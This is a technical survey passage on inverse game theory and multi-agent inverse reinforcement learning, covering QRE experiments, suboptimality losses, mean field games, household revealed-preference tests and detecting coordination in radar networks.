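*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports an experiment that tests several decision rules together. Participants played a version of matching pennies once. Each entry gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 80, 40 (second version: 320, 40) | 40, 80 |
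| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the first version, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each action half the time, and the participants came close to that. The second version raises one of the row player's payoffs from 80 to 320. In a Nash equilibrium with mixed actions, each player's frequencies must leave the *other* player indifferent. The column player's payoffs haven't changed, so the row player should still choose Top half the time. The column player should now choose Left with a probability q that satisfies

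320q + 40(1 − q) = 40q + 80(1 − q),

which gives q = 12.5%. A team that wanted the highest total payoff would always choose Top and Left, for a total of 360 instead of 120.

| | Row player chooses Top | Column player chooses Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Team maximising the total | 100% | 100% |
| QRE with λ = 25 | 84% | 25% |
| Observed | 96% | 16% |

The column players' behaviour counts against the team. Left never lowers the total, whatever the row player does, so even an error-prone teammate would choose it at least half the time. A noisy controller that weighted the two players' payoffs differently would do no better. Top-right and bottom-left have the same payoffs, so it would choose them equally often, whereas the observed frequencies imply about 81% for one and less than 1% for the other. (The game also has no potential, so no shared reward could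 reproduce the players' responses to every partner.)

The row players' behaviour is evidence against Nash equilibrium. Noisy individual play explains the direction of their shift. If column players choose Left by mistake slightly more than 12.5% of the time, Top becomes the better action, and row players choose it more often.

A good fit is little evidence for a model if its noise can explain any behaviour. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, discuss an objection by Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, who showed that the QRE in its most general form can fit any behaviour in any one-season game, which is the same problem as with the unrestricted planner. The general form can do this because it lets errors differ between actions. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 2. If an agent overestimates the first by 2 nine times out of ten and underestimates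 it by 18 the tenth time, his average error is zero, but he picks the worse action 90% of the time.

Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers normally assume independent errors with the same distribution for every action, so that agents choose better actions more often. In the second version of the game, this assumption alone implies that Top is chosen more than half the time and Left between 12.5% and 50% of the time. The observed frequencies satisfy both conditions, which less than a fifth of the possible combinations of these two frequencies do.

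The usual logit form of the QRE fits less well. If both players have the same λ, no value of λ makes row players choose Top more than about 85% of the time. An exact fit requires a λ of about 3.5 for row players and 22 for column players. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) also found little support for the logit QRE's predictions about how the size of payoffs affects behavior in similar games, and a significantly better fit when the model allowed players to differ.

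The assumption of equilibrium may be the problem, because the participants played once and couldn't learn how others behaved. Suppose the row player expects the column player to choose each column with equal probability, and the column player anticipates this. At λ = 25, the row player would choose Top 99% of the time and the column player would choose Left 17% of the time. These predictions are closer to the data than those of any QRE with a single λ, but they depend on assuming, without independent evidence, that column players think one step further ahead than row players.

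These differences affect the payoffs an observer would infer. Suppose an observer knew all the payoffs except the two in the top-left cell, which are really 320 and 40. From the observed frequencies, an observer who assumed a Nash equilibrium would infer 250 and 78, and so conclude that the column player hardly minds that outcome. One who assumed a QRE with λ = 25 would infer about 750 and 35.

Noise in players' responses helps an observer only if the observer knows its form and size. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and watches a follower respond. Learning the follower's payoffs from perfect responses takes exponentially many observations in the worst case, and noisy responses avoid this. But the method takes the noise level as given, and the estimates the paper cites from human experiments vary by a factor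 of four. An error of that size in the noise level would carry over to every inferred payoff difference.

### Allowing for imperfect equilibria

An observer can measure how far behaviour is from an equilibrium instead of requiring an exact one. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) use the same measure as Goktas and colleagues, the total amount the agents could gain by each deviating alone. Feik and colleagues choose the payoffs that minimise this loss on average, fixing the payoffs' scale to exclude the all-zero solution. If payoffs are weighted sums of known features, the loss is convex in the weights, so gradient methods can minimise it without getting stuck in a local minimum. Each step requires only the agents' individual best responses, which are often much easier to compute than an equilibrium.

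A common alternative uses the slope of each agent's payoff, which is how fast the payoff would change if the agent adjusted its action slightly. In an equilibrium, no slope points towards a better action. With noisy data, however, this method can make all the slopes small by inferring nearly flat payoffs, under which almost any behaviour looks like an equilibrium. The suboptimality loss also accounts for how payoffs curve away from the observed action.

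Feik and colleagues prove that

(μ − L/2) × prediction error ≤ suboptimality loss ≤ slope-based loss.

The prediction error is the squared distance from the observed behaviour to the nearest equilibrium of the inferred game. L limits how sharply an agent's payoff curves as its own action changes, and μ measures how strongly the agents' combined incentives push them back towards equilibrium. A small loss guarantees a small prediction error if μ is greater than L/2. In the earlier Cournot example with two firms, μ = 1 and L = 2, so the bound gives no guarantee. If each firm also had a cost of γq²/2 for producing q units, with γ > 0, μ − L/2 would be γ/2 and the guarantee would hold.

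They tested the slope-based method and the suboptimality loss on 50 simulated games, each with 20 firms that sold in some of seven markets. With 20 nearly noiseless observations per game, both methods predicted behaviour in new market conditions almost perfectly. Once the noise reached about 5% of the size of the firms' outputs, the slope-based method's errors rose sharply, while the suboptimality loss remained accurate over a much wider range of noise. In noisy conditions, more observations improved the predictions from the suboptimality loss but made the slope-based predictions worse.

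Feik and colleagues point out that predictions can be perfect even when the inferred payoffs are wrong. The method also assumes that each agent has its own goal. In the Cournot example, two firms in a cartel each produce 3 units at a cost of 3 per unit. An observer who sees only this output and doesn't know the cost can explain it as an exact Nash equilibrium with a cost of 6 per unit. The loss is then zero, and the cartel looks like two competitors with high costs.

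### Learning from agents that are still learning

Agents who haven't reached equilibrium can reveal more than those who have. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) infer payoffs from how agents change their behaviour over repeated rounds. They assume each agent keeps a score for every action and, after each round, moves each score part of the way towards what that action would have earned, given what the others did. The agent then usually picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), where β plays the role of 1/λ, and occasionally picks one at random.

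The observer sees only the actions. DIML starts with a candidate payoff rule, calculates what every alternative action would have earned under it, and uses the results to update the agents' scores. It then adjusts the rule to make the agents' actual next moves more probable. Because the others keep changing their behaviour, each agent responds to many different situations, somewhat as if an experimenter had varied its partners. An and Du prove, for a simplified model in which each agent responds directly to the others' current actions, that this variation identifies the differences between an agent's payoffs for its own actions, given any actions by the others. The part of the payoff that depends only on what others do cannot be identified, as in the Stag Hunt.

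The simulations included four agents with payoffs from a randomly generated neural network, three agents who faced congestion tolls or public-goods subsidies, and groups of 40 to 300 agents. In the four-agent test, DIML recovered payoff differences more accurately than a method that fitted a separate number to every table entry. With tolls and subsidies, a method that was given the form of the payoff rule did better than DIML. DIML's errors in payoff differences remained very small in the largest groups, but its predictions of joint behaviour got worse as the groups grew.

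An and Du also ran DIML with incorrect learning parameters, such as the wrong β. Its predictions of what the agents would do with different learning parameters were then far off. For example, suppose an agent with β = 2 gains 1 by choosing its better action, which it picks 88% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers a gain of 2 and fits the data perfectly. But if the agent becomes noisier and β falls to 1, the agent will pick the better action 73% of the time, while the observer still predicts 88%. DIML doesn't assume equilibrium, but the rewards it infers still depend on the learning rule it assumes.

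DIML attributes the payoffs to an outside mechanism, such as a platform's bonus scheme, rather than to the agents' own preferences. Behaviour alone can't show which of the two is the source either. A skipper who dislikes overfishing as much as a 3-tonne fine behaves like one who faces that fine. Likewise, agents who seem to share a goal may be responding to a scheme that pays each of them for the group's total.

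### Agents who misjudge each other

Many multi-agent methods assume that agents know one another's goals. When this assumption is false, two agents with the same goal can appear to have different ones. For example, two skippers who both want to haul the net together will miss each other if each is wrong about where the other is heading.

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) models what each agent believes about its partner's goals. The researcher supplies a few candidate rewards, called profiles. The method estimates how probable each profile would seem to someone watching the partner's actions, and updates these probabilities at every step. It then infers each agent's reward separately, treating that agent's behaviour as a response to a partner who might have any of the profiles.

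In their test, a simulated Medic and Explorer searched a grid for victims, and both had to be present to evacuate anyone. The data were 16 runs of 25 steps. The researchers compared what the method inferred about the Medic when it was given the Explorer's true reward, when it had to infer that reward from profiles that included the true one, and when it had to infer it from profiles that didn't.

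| Medic's reward weight | True | Partner's reward known | Inferred, true profile included | Inferred, true profile excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Treating victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Inferring the partner's reward did about as well as knowing it, but all three versions inferred rewards that were far from the true one, giving waiting about as much weight as evacuating victims. A Medic often has to wait for the Explorer before they can evacuate anyone, so the method may have inferred that waiting was a goal when it was only a means to evacuation. The inferred rewards still reproduced the behaviour fairly well. On one measure, the resulting behaviour differed from the Medic's demonstrations by between 4.5 and 7.5, compared with 2.4 for a fresh simulation with the true reward and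 30.6 for one with the opposite reward.

When the method assumed that each agent believed its partner had the opposite goals, the inferred weights never settled. So a large enough error about the agents' beliefs can be detected from the inference itself, at least when the other assumptions are right. The inflated weight on waiting came with no such sign, and the researchers could detect it only because they had chosen the true rewards themselves.

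## Populations: the reward of a society and the reward of a member

Modelling what every agent believes about every other becomes impractical with thousands of agents. A mean field game simplifies the problem by treating the agents as interchangeable and so numerous that no single one affects the whole. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, describe such a game from the point of view of one typical agent. The agent has a state s, such as its location, and the mean field μ is the distribution of everyone else's states. The agent's reward for taking action a, r(s,a,μ), depends on the others only through μ.

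In a mean field equilibrium, each agent follows a policy that is optimal for it when μ is held fixed, and μ is the distribution that results when everyone follows that policy. The social optimum is the policy with the highest average reward when everyone follows it. Mean field control is the search for this policy, and it accounts for how changing the policy changes μ.

Suppose commuters can cross a river by a tunnel or a bridge. The tunnel always takes one hour, and the bridge takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The bridge is quicker whenever x is below 1, so in equilibrium everyone takes the bridge and spends an hour crossing. The average time is (1 − x) + x² hours, which is lowest at x = ½. Half the drivers then take an hour and half take 30 minutes, so the average is 45 minutes. The ratio of the equilibrium average to the lowest possible average, here 4/3, is the price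 of anarchy.

### The population as one decision-maker

Yang, Ye and colleagues inferred a reward for a whole population by treating it as a single decision-maker (*Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, 2017). Its state is the distribution of people over individual states, its action is a table of the probabilities of moving from each individual state to each other one, and its reward is the population's average reward. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so single-agent IRL applies.

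Yang and colleagues tried the method on 406 Twitter users in Atlanta, recording how their posts were spread over 15 topics each hour from 9am to midnight for 27 days. The inferred reward was highest when many users were on popular topics and tended to move to more popular ones. On six held-out test days, the method's predictions of the final distribution had 58% less error than those of a standard time-series model. They caution that linking such rewards to any real optimisation by the population would need more evidence.

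Yang and colleagues also claimed that the optimal policy of this single decision-maker is an equilibrium of the original game, provided that the others' current actions don't directly affect an agent's reward. Chen and colleagues reply that this policy is a social optimum, so the method is valid only for fully cooperative agents. The river crossing example supports Chen and colleagues. If drivers choose a route today and travel tomorrow, the game meets the condition, but its equilibrium is x = 1 and the single decision-maker would choose x = ½. The proof by Yang and colleagues starts with a person for whom the value of being in each state tomorrow is fixed, but ends with a decision-maker whose action changes tomorrow's crowd and therefore those values.

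An analyst who makes this mistake infers the wrong reward. Suppose he knows that the tunnel takes an hour and that the bridge takes cx hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, but he doesn't know c. He sees every driver take the bridge. If he assumes the drivers are in equilibrium, the full bridge can't be slower than the tunnel, so c is at most 1. If he assumes they are at a social optimum, the average time 1 − x + cx² must keep falling until x reaches 1, so he concludes that c is at most 0.5, which rules out the true value of 1.

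With c = 0.5, the analyst's objective is 1 − x + x²/2, which is a potential of the drivers' game (with the sign reversed, since these are costs), so it predicts their behaviour correctly. If improvements cut the tunnel time to 0.6 hours, he predicts that 60% will take the bridge, and they do, because the bridge then also takes 0.6 hours. For any tunnel time k up to 1, the equilibrium is x = k, as he predicts. Observing more tunnel times would only make him more confident in the wrong value of c.

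His mistake matters once he gives advice. With the faster tunnel, the average time is lowest when only 30% of drivers take the bridge.

| Share on the bridge | True average time | Average time if c were 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (equilibrium) | 0.60 hours | 0.42 hours |
| 30% (social optimum) | 0.51 hours | 0.465 hours |

The analyst would oppose a toll that moved half of the bridge's drivers to the tunnel, even though the toll would cut the average time by 15%.

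The same ambiguity affects whole road networks. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) estimated how traffic slows travel on the roads of Eastern Massachusetts, using average speeds on more than 13,000 road segments for every minute of 2012. They derived traffic flows from the speeds and assumed that drivers were in a selfish equilibrium. In their model, a road's travel time is its empty-road time multiplied by f(u), where u is the flow as a fraction of the road's capacity and f is an increasing function with f(0) = 1.

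An analyst who assumed a social optimum could explain the same flows by replacing f(u) with its average between 0 and u. The total travel time under the replacement equals the potential that selfish drivers minimise under f. If f(u) = 1 + 0.15u⁴, for example, the replacement is 1 + 0.03u⁴, which also starts at 1 and increases, so the restrictions on f don't exclude it. This analyst would conclude that the drivers were already using the network as well as possible. Timing cars on congested roads would show which function is right, because the two imply different delays.

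### Inferring the member's reward

Chen and colleagues infer the reward of a typical individual instead. Write J(μ,π) for the total reward that an agent expects if it follows π while the population's distribution is μ. For the observed μ and π, the two approaches look for rewards that satisfy these conditions for every alternative policy π′:

- population level: J(μ,π) ≥ J(μ′,π′), where μ′ is the distribution that results if everyone switches to π′
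- individual level: J(μ,π) ≥ J(μ,π′).

The individual-level method estimates μ from the data and keeps it fixed while searching for the reward. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the true reward satisfies their condition. The all-zero reward does too, so this doesn't guarantee that the method will find the true one. As in smaller groups, the data also can't reveal the part of the reward that depends only on what others do, which here is any function of μ alone. This problem is especially hard to avoid in a population because no individual can influence μ.

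Their case for using the method on cooperative populations rests partly on the remark that a social optimum is a particular equilibrium, and that a unique equilibrium is also a social optimum. Neither is true in general. The river crossing has only one equilibrium, which isn't the optimum. Its optimum isn't an equilibrium, because a driver in the tunnel could save half an hour by taking the bridge.

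One of their test models, a version of rock-paper-scissors, is another counterexample. In its only one-step equilibrium, about 34% of agents play rock, 26% paper and 40% scissors, and each earns about 0.55. The average reward is highest, at 1, when half play paper and half play scissors, but those playing paper then earn −1 and could earn 3 by switching to scissors.

Other work on mean field games generally distinguishes the equilibrium from the social optimum. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) describes social optima as unstable because an individual can gain by deviating. *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2018) shows that, in the main case it analyses, an efficient equilibrium exists from every starting distribution only if an agent's position does not affect the others' total cost. The bridge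 example does not meet this condition, because each extra driver on the bridge delays everyone else there. There are exceptions, such as a game of charging electric vehicles, cited in *Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization* (2017), in which the equilibrium approaches the social optimum as the number of agents grows.

The remark would be correct for a finite group in which each driver wants to minimise everyone's total travel time, since any joint maximum of a shared reward is an equilibrium. But in an infinite population, one driver has no effect on the average time. If drivers cared only about that average, any division of traffic would be an equilibrium, even one that puts everyone on the bridge. To reach the optimum, drivers would have to plan jointly or take into account the delay they each cause others.

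Individual-level inference can therefore go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the drivers coordinate and half of them take the bridge. An analyst who assumes an equilibrium concludes that the bridge takes an hour at x = ½, so he infers c = 2 instead of 1.

### How the two methods compare

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on five simulated models with 100 agents each. The demonstrations came from an equilibrium in three models and from a social optimum in the other two. They measured the distance between the socially optimal policies under the inferred and true rewards, averaged over 10 runs. They compared social optima because a social optimum is more likely than an equilibrium to be unique.

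In the original environments, the individual-level method came close to the experts in all five models, but the population-level method did so only in the two cooperative ones. The individual-level method also needed fewer demonstrations, because each run of a model gives it 100 individual trajectories and the population-level method only one. The researchers then changed how the environments responded to the agents' actions and recomputed the optimal policies without retraining the rewards. In the figures below, lower is better and zero would be a perfect match.

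| Model | Demonstrations | Individual-level deviation | Population-level deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment in product quality | Equilibrium | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Malware spread | Equilibrium | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Equilibrium | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Virus infection | Social optimum | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Left-right | Social optimum | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The individual-level method is clearly better in the first two models and only slightly better in the others. The average rewards that the inferred policies earned are closer together, and the population-level method did marginally better on this measure in both cooperative models. (The scale of these figures is unclear. The experts' total in rock-paper-scissors is about 94, but the published reward allows at most 1 per step over 50 steps.)

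This comparison tests whether a method infers the population's welfare correctly, rather than just its behaviour. The analyst with c = 0.5 would predict the traffic perfectly but fail this test, because his social optimum has everyone on the bridge.

The investment model also makes it unclear what the low deviations mean. A firm gains 0.03 per step for each unit of its own product's quality and loses 0.2 for each unit of the average quality. No firm can change the average, so the loss doesn't affect its behaviour, and it does better by investing. For the firms together, each unit of average quality is a net loss of 0.17 per step, so nobody invests at the social optimum. The firms' behaviour contains no evidence of the loss, yet the individual-level method came close to the right optimum. Since the data can't explain this, the reason may be the design or training of the neural network that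 represents the reward.

The cooperative models also do not show convincingly that the individual-level method handles every kind of cooperation. In the left-right model, agents choose between two places and dislike crowds, so an even split is both an equilibrium and the social optimum. The virus model is a better test because people who keep their distance also protect others, a benefit that a selfish person would ignore.

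Another simulation, also with 10 runs, had two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid. In one version, each agent was rewarded for its own moves, attacks and kills, with a smaller penalty for attacking when allies were nearby. In the other, each agent received its army's average reward. The individual-level method recovered rewards more accurately in the first version and needed fewer demonstrations in both.

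### Altruism as a measured quantity

Real populations may mix selfishness and cooperation. In a standard mean field game, fishers overexploit a common stock because one fisher's restraint does not affect it. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, note that real communities often avoid this. They propose one model in which every agent is partly altruistic and another in which some agents are fully cooperative and the rest are selfish.

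Suppose that a driver at the river crossing counts his own travel time plus κ times the delay he causes to others. The bridge takes him cx hours. Joining it also slows a share x of the drivers at a rate of c, which adds another cx to the total. He therefore treats the bridge as if it took c(1 + κ)x hours, and in equilibrium

x = 1/[c(1 + κ)],

provided that this is at most 1. Selfish drivers have κ = 0, and κ = 1 gives the social optimum.

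If half the drivers take the bridge, then c(1 + κ) = 2. The drivers may be fully altruistic (κ = 1) with c = 1, half altruistic (κ = 0.5) with c = 4/3, or selfish (κ = 0) with c = 2. Changing the tunnel time to k only multiplies x by k, so the analyst would have to time the bridge to separate κ from c.

The flow also doesn't show how altruism is distributed. With c = 1 and κ = 0.5 for everyone, two-thirds of the drivers take the bridge. The share is the same if two-thirds of the drivers are selfish and take the bridge, while the rest are fully altruistic and take the tunnel. Here a faster tunnel would distinguish the two populations. If it took 0.9 hours, the share on the bridge would fall to 60% in the uniform population but stay at two-thirds in the mixed one.

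Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, show how an observer could estimate a uniform level of altruism together with the cost of labour. In their model, an agent's state s could be its wealth from exploiting a common resource, and its action a is the effort that changes s. Apart from constants, its cost at each moment is

c_a a² + c_s s² + c_μ[λm + (1 − λ)m_own]².

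Here m is the average state of the population and m_own is the agent's own expected state. A regulator sets c_s and c_μ to discourage overexploitation but doesn't know the labour cost c_a or the level of altruism, 1 − λ. A selfish agent (λ = 1) takes m as given. A fully altruistic agent (λ = 0) acts as if the population average moved with its own expected state, which produces the social optimum.

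In equilibrium, the agent's effort is a straight-line function of its state:

a = k(t)s + b(t).

The slope k(t) depends on the labour cost and not on altruism. An agent with a lower labour cost adjusts its effort more strongly to its own state. Altruism adds a concern for the agent's effect on the average, but one more unit of s has the same effect on that average whether the agent is rich or poor. Altruism therefore shifts every agent's effort by the same amount and affects only the intercept b(t). The intercept is zero for selfish agents, because they ignore an average they can't change. The observer finds c_a from the slope and then 1 − λ from the intercept.

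This works because the regulator already knows the other costs. The slope gives only the ratio of c_s to c_a, and altruism enters the intercept only through the product c_μ(1 − λ). An altruism level of 0.1 with c_μ = 1 has the same effect as a level of 0.2 with c_μ = 0.5. The method can therefore separate altruism from the cost of labour, but not from how much agents mind the population average, just as κ and c in the bridge example can't be separated using one flow.

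The experiments used simulated data from 100 agents, with a true altruism level of 0.1 and a labour cost of 1. The error in the estimated labour cost was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Such a small error is expected because the simulated actions were an exact straight-line function of the state, so any two agents in different states determine the line. The estimates of altruism became more precise as the number of observations of the whole population rose from 1 to 50, and they were only slightly more variable when the labour cost was also unknown.

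Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi didn't test the method on real behaviour or on agents outside equilibrium. The model could be tested against data, because the same labour cost has to explain the slope at every moment. Their algorithm calculates the labour cost from the slope halfway through the period and doesn't check whether the slope at other times gives the same value.

Even a precise estimate of κ doesn't show whether the concern for others is the agents' own, just as fishers' behavior doesn't show whether they dislike overfishing or are avoiding a fine. Carmona and colleagues introduced the same kind of mixture of selfish and social costs to give selfish agents better incentives. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues propose navigation systems that recommend socially optimal routes to all drivers. If drivers followed such a system's recommendations across the river, an analyst who knew the bridge's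 true c would infer κ = 1, although the drivers might care only about having a route chosen for them.

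## Testing whether a group's choices are efficient for its members

The methods described so far assume a solution concept and then infer rewards. Economists who study households often start by asking whether any preferences could explain what a household buys. They first treat the household as one decision-maker, and then as several people who choose efficiently, so that no member could be better off without making another worse off. A household's purchases can fail these tests because the economists assume that people prefer more of a good to less, which rules out the all-zero reward that would explain any purchase.

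### Choices that one utility can explain

Economists call a reward over bundles of goods a utility. In observation k, a buyer faces prices αₖ and buys the bundle βₖ, which costs αₖ·βₖ. If another bundle would have cost no more, the buyer could have bought it instead, so the chosen bundle must be at least as good. If the other bundle would have cost less, the chosen one must be strictly better, because the buyer could have bought the other bundle and something extra for the same money.

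Suppose a couple, A and B, buy bread and cheese in two different weeks.

| | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Bread bought | Cheese bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Week 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

Suppose the couple maximized a single utility that increases with both goods. In the first week they could have bought the second week's bundle with 3 left over, so the first bundle must be strictly better. The same reasoning applied to the second week implies that the second bundle is strictly better than the first, so no such utility can explain both choices. After seeing the first week, an observer who assumed one utility would have predicted fewer than 3 units of cheese in the second, but the couple bought 4.

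The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this check to cycles of any length. If each bundle in a chain cost at least as much as the next one would have cost at the same prices, then the first bundle is at least as good as the last. GARP requires that the first bundle was not cheaper than the last when the buyer chose the last.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is also sufficient. As Krishnamurthy presents the theorem, choices satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers φₖ and positive numbers wₖ such that, for all observations k and s,

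φₛ − φₖ ≤ wₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ).

Here φₖ is the utility of bundle k, and wₖ is how much utility one more unit of money would have added. For the couple, the two inequalities are φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −3w₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −3w₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(w₁ + w₂), which is impossible. When the inequalities do have a solution, the formula

U(β) = minₖ [φₖ + wₖ αₖ·(β − βₖ)]

gives a utility that explains every choice. It is one of many, since any increasing transformation of a utility ranks the bundles in the same way. This utility is also concave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities. A finite set of choices can therefore never show that a buyer's utility isn't concave, because if any increasing utility fits, a concave one does too.

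### Households with one utility or several

The *unitary model* of the household assumes a single utility function. The *collective model*, which Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, gives each member a utility function and assumes only that the outcome is Pareto efficient. If these functions are concave, an efficient household acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The weights measure each member's influence and may change with prices and incomes.

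The collective model can explain the couple's purchases of bread and cheese. Suppose that A eats only bread, B eats only cheese, and each one's utility is the logarithm of the amount eaten. If A's weight is μ and B's is 1 − μ, the couple spend a fraction μ of their budget on bread. Their purchases fit μ = 8/9 in the first week and μ = 1/9 in the second. If the weights had stayed the same, the weighted sum of their utilities would have been a single utility for the couple, and their purchases would have satisfied GARP. The violation therefore shows that no fixed collective reward explains their choices, but it doesn't show that they are inefficient.

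Economists with data on many households often test the two models through the way purchases respond to prices. Let qᵢ be the amount bought of good i, pⱼ the price of good j and x total spending. The Slutsky matrix has the entries

Sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂qᵢ/∂x,

which measure the response of good i to the price of good j after compensating the household for the loss of purchasing power. Under the unitary model this matrix is symmetric, so a dearer loaf affects cheese purchases as much as dearer cheese affects bread purchases.

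In a collective household with two members, prices also affect purchases by changing μ. This adds the term

(∂qᵢ/∂μ)(∂μ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂μ/∂x)

to each entry. The first factor depends only on i and the second only on j, so the added terms form a matrix of rank one. The collective model therefore requires the Slutsky matrix to be the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank at most one. Testing this takes at least five goods. With four or fewer, the condition always holds, because the household spends its whole budget and only relative prices matter.

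Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, derived this condition and applied it to Canadian spending surveys. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and they did not reject the rank-one condition for couples. These results are expected if each person has a stable utility and couples bargain efficiently. The rank-one condition is weaker than symmetry, though, so it was less likely to be rejected anyway.

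Browning and Chiappori also considered influences on bargaining that don't affect what anyone likes, such as which partner earns the income. In the unitary model, these have no effect once total income is fixed. In the collective model, they act only through μ, so any two of them must affect all goods in the same proportions. If a shift in earnings changes bread purchases twice as much as a change in divorce law does, it must also change cheese purchases twice as much. For couples, Browning and Chiappori rejected the unitary prediction but not the collective model's restrictions.

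### How much data it takes to reject efficiency

When an observer sees only the household's total purchases, the collective model can explain a wide range of data. A model with two members can explain any two observations, because A may have consumed everything in the first and B everything in the second. It can also explain any number of observations of two goods, because A may consume all of one good and B all of the other, and someone who consumes a single good can never violate GARP.

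Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, gave a version of the test that applies GARP-like conditions directly to prices and quantities, without estimating how purchases respond to prices. They showed that rejecting efficiency for two members requires at least three goods and three observations. For example, efficiency is rejected for a couple who buy only one unit of the most expensive good in each of three observations, if that good costs 3, the other two cost 1 each, and a different good is the most expensive each time.

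Each week the couple spend 3, and at that week's prices the bundles from the other two weeks would together cost 2. At those prices, at least one partner's share must cost more than either of that partner's shares from the other weeks. Otherwise, each partner's share would cost no more than one of their shares from another week, and the couple's spending would total at most 2, not 3. A partner whose share costs more than the other two must strictly prefer it to both. With three weeks and two partners, this must be true of the same partner in at least two weeks, say weeks 1 and 2. That partner then strictly prefers the first share to the second and the second to the first, which is a contradiction.

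Even when a group's purchases are consistent with efficiency, they may not reveal the members' preferences. The bread and cheese purchases are equally compatible with A eating only bread and with A eating everything in the first week and nothing in the second. *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009) shows that the general model is not identified even if an observer knows the group's total purchases at all prices. But if each member abstains from at least one good, and the observer knows which, the observer can generally recover the features of preferences and bargaining that matter for the members' welfare. In multi-agent IRL, knowing how agents' rewards are related serves the same purpose.

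### From households to radars and drones

Krishnamurthy applies the collective model to machines. His observer knows the total consumption of P agents and a minimum amount that each agent consumed. The test is whether each total can be divided among the agents so that the division respects these minimums and every agent satisfies GARP. This can be solved as a mixed-integer linear program, with continuous variables for the amounts and yes-or-no variables for whether an agent could have afforded, in one observation, the bundle it consumed in another. With N observations, there are PN² yes-or-no variables.

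Knowing the shares can make efficiency much easier to reject. If an observer knew that the couple split everything equally, each partner would have had 2 units of bread and half a unit of cheese in the first week, and the reverse in the second. Both partners' consumption would then violate GARP, so two observations of two goods would be enough to reject efficiency.

Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022), in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, imagine a target that wants to know whether the radars tracking it are coordinating. The target's manoeuvres play the role of prices, and the quality of each radar's measurements plays the role of purchases. Better measurements use more power, so a limit on the network's total power acts as a household budget. Coordination means that the radars divide this power in a Pareto-efficient way, given a separate utility for each radar.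 If the target observes each radar's choices, the test requires numbers φₖᵖ and positive wₖᵖ for each radar p such that

φₛᵖ − φₖᵖ ≤ wₖᵖ αₖ·(βₛᵖ − βₖᵖ).

These inequalities form an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve than the mixed-integer one.

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) reverse the roles, so that a radar observes a group of drones. The radar's signals now act as prices and the drones' manoeuvres as purchases. The budget is a limit on how precisely the radar can track the group, because the drones want to stay hidden. This part of the analogy is less convincing. A "purchase" measures how unpredictably a drone moves, and unpredictable movement makes tracking less precise, so it is unclear why a wish to stay hidden would limit that unpredictability.

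### Noisy observations

Measurement errors will often leave the inequalities without a solution even if the group is efficient. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, therefore find the smallest slack Φ that must be added to every cost difference αₖ·(βₛᵖ − βₖᵖ) for all the agents' inequalities to have a solution. If the couple's purchases are treated as those of a single buyer, Φ is 3, a third of the weekly budget.

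They assume that each observed response is the true response plus independent noise whose distribution the observer knows. If the true responses satisfy the inequalities, the noise can never require a slack of more than

Ψ = max αₖ·(εₖᵖ − εₛᵖ),

where εₖᵖ is the error in observing agent p's response in observation k, and the maximum runs over all agents and all pairs of different observations. The observer simulates the noise many times to learn how Ψ is distributed, and then calculates the probability that Ψ exceeds the slack found in the data. If this probability is below a chosen threshold γ, the detector rejects coordination.

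When coordination is real, the test rejects it with probability at most γ, because Φ is then no larger than Ψ, and Ψ would fall below the threshold only a fraction γ of the time. The guarantee doesn't limit the probability of the opposite error, declaring coordination when there is none. Someone deciding whether to treat a group of drones as a coordinated attack would want to know both error probabilities.

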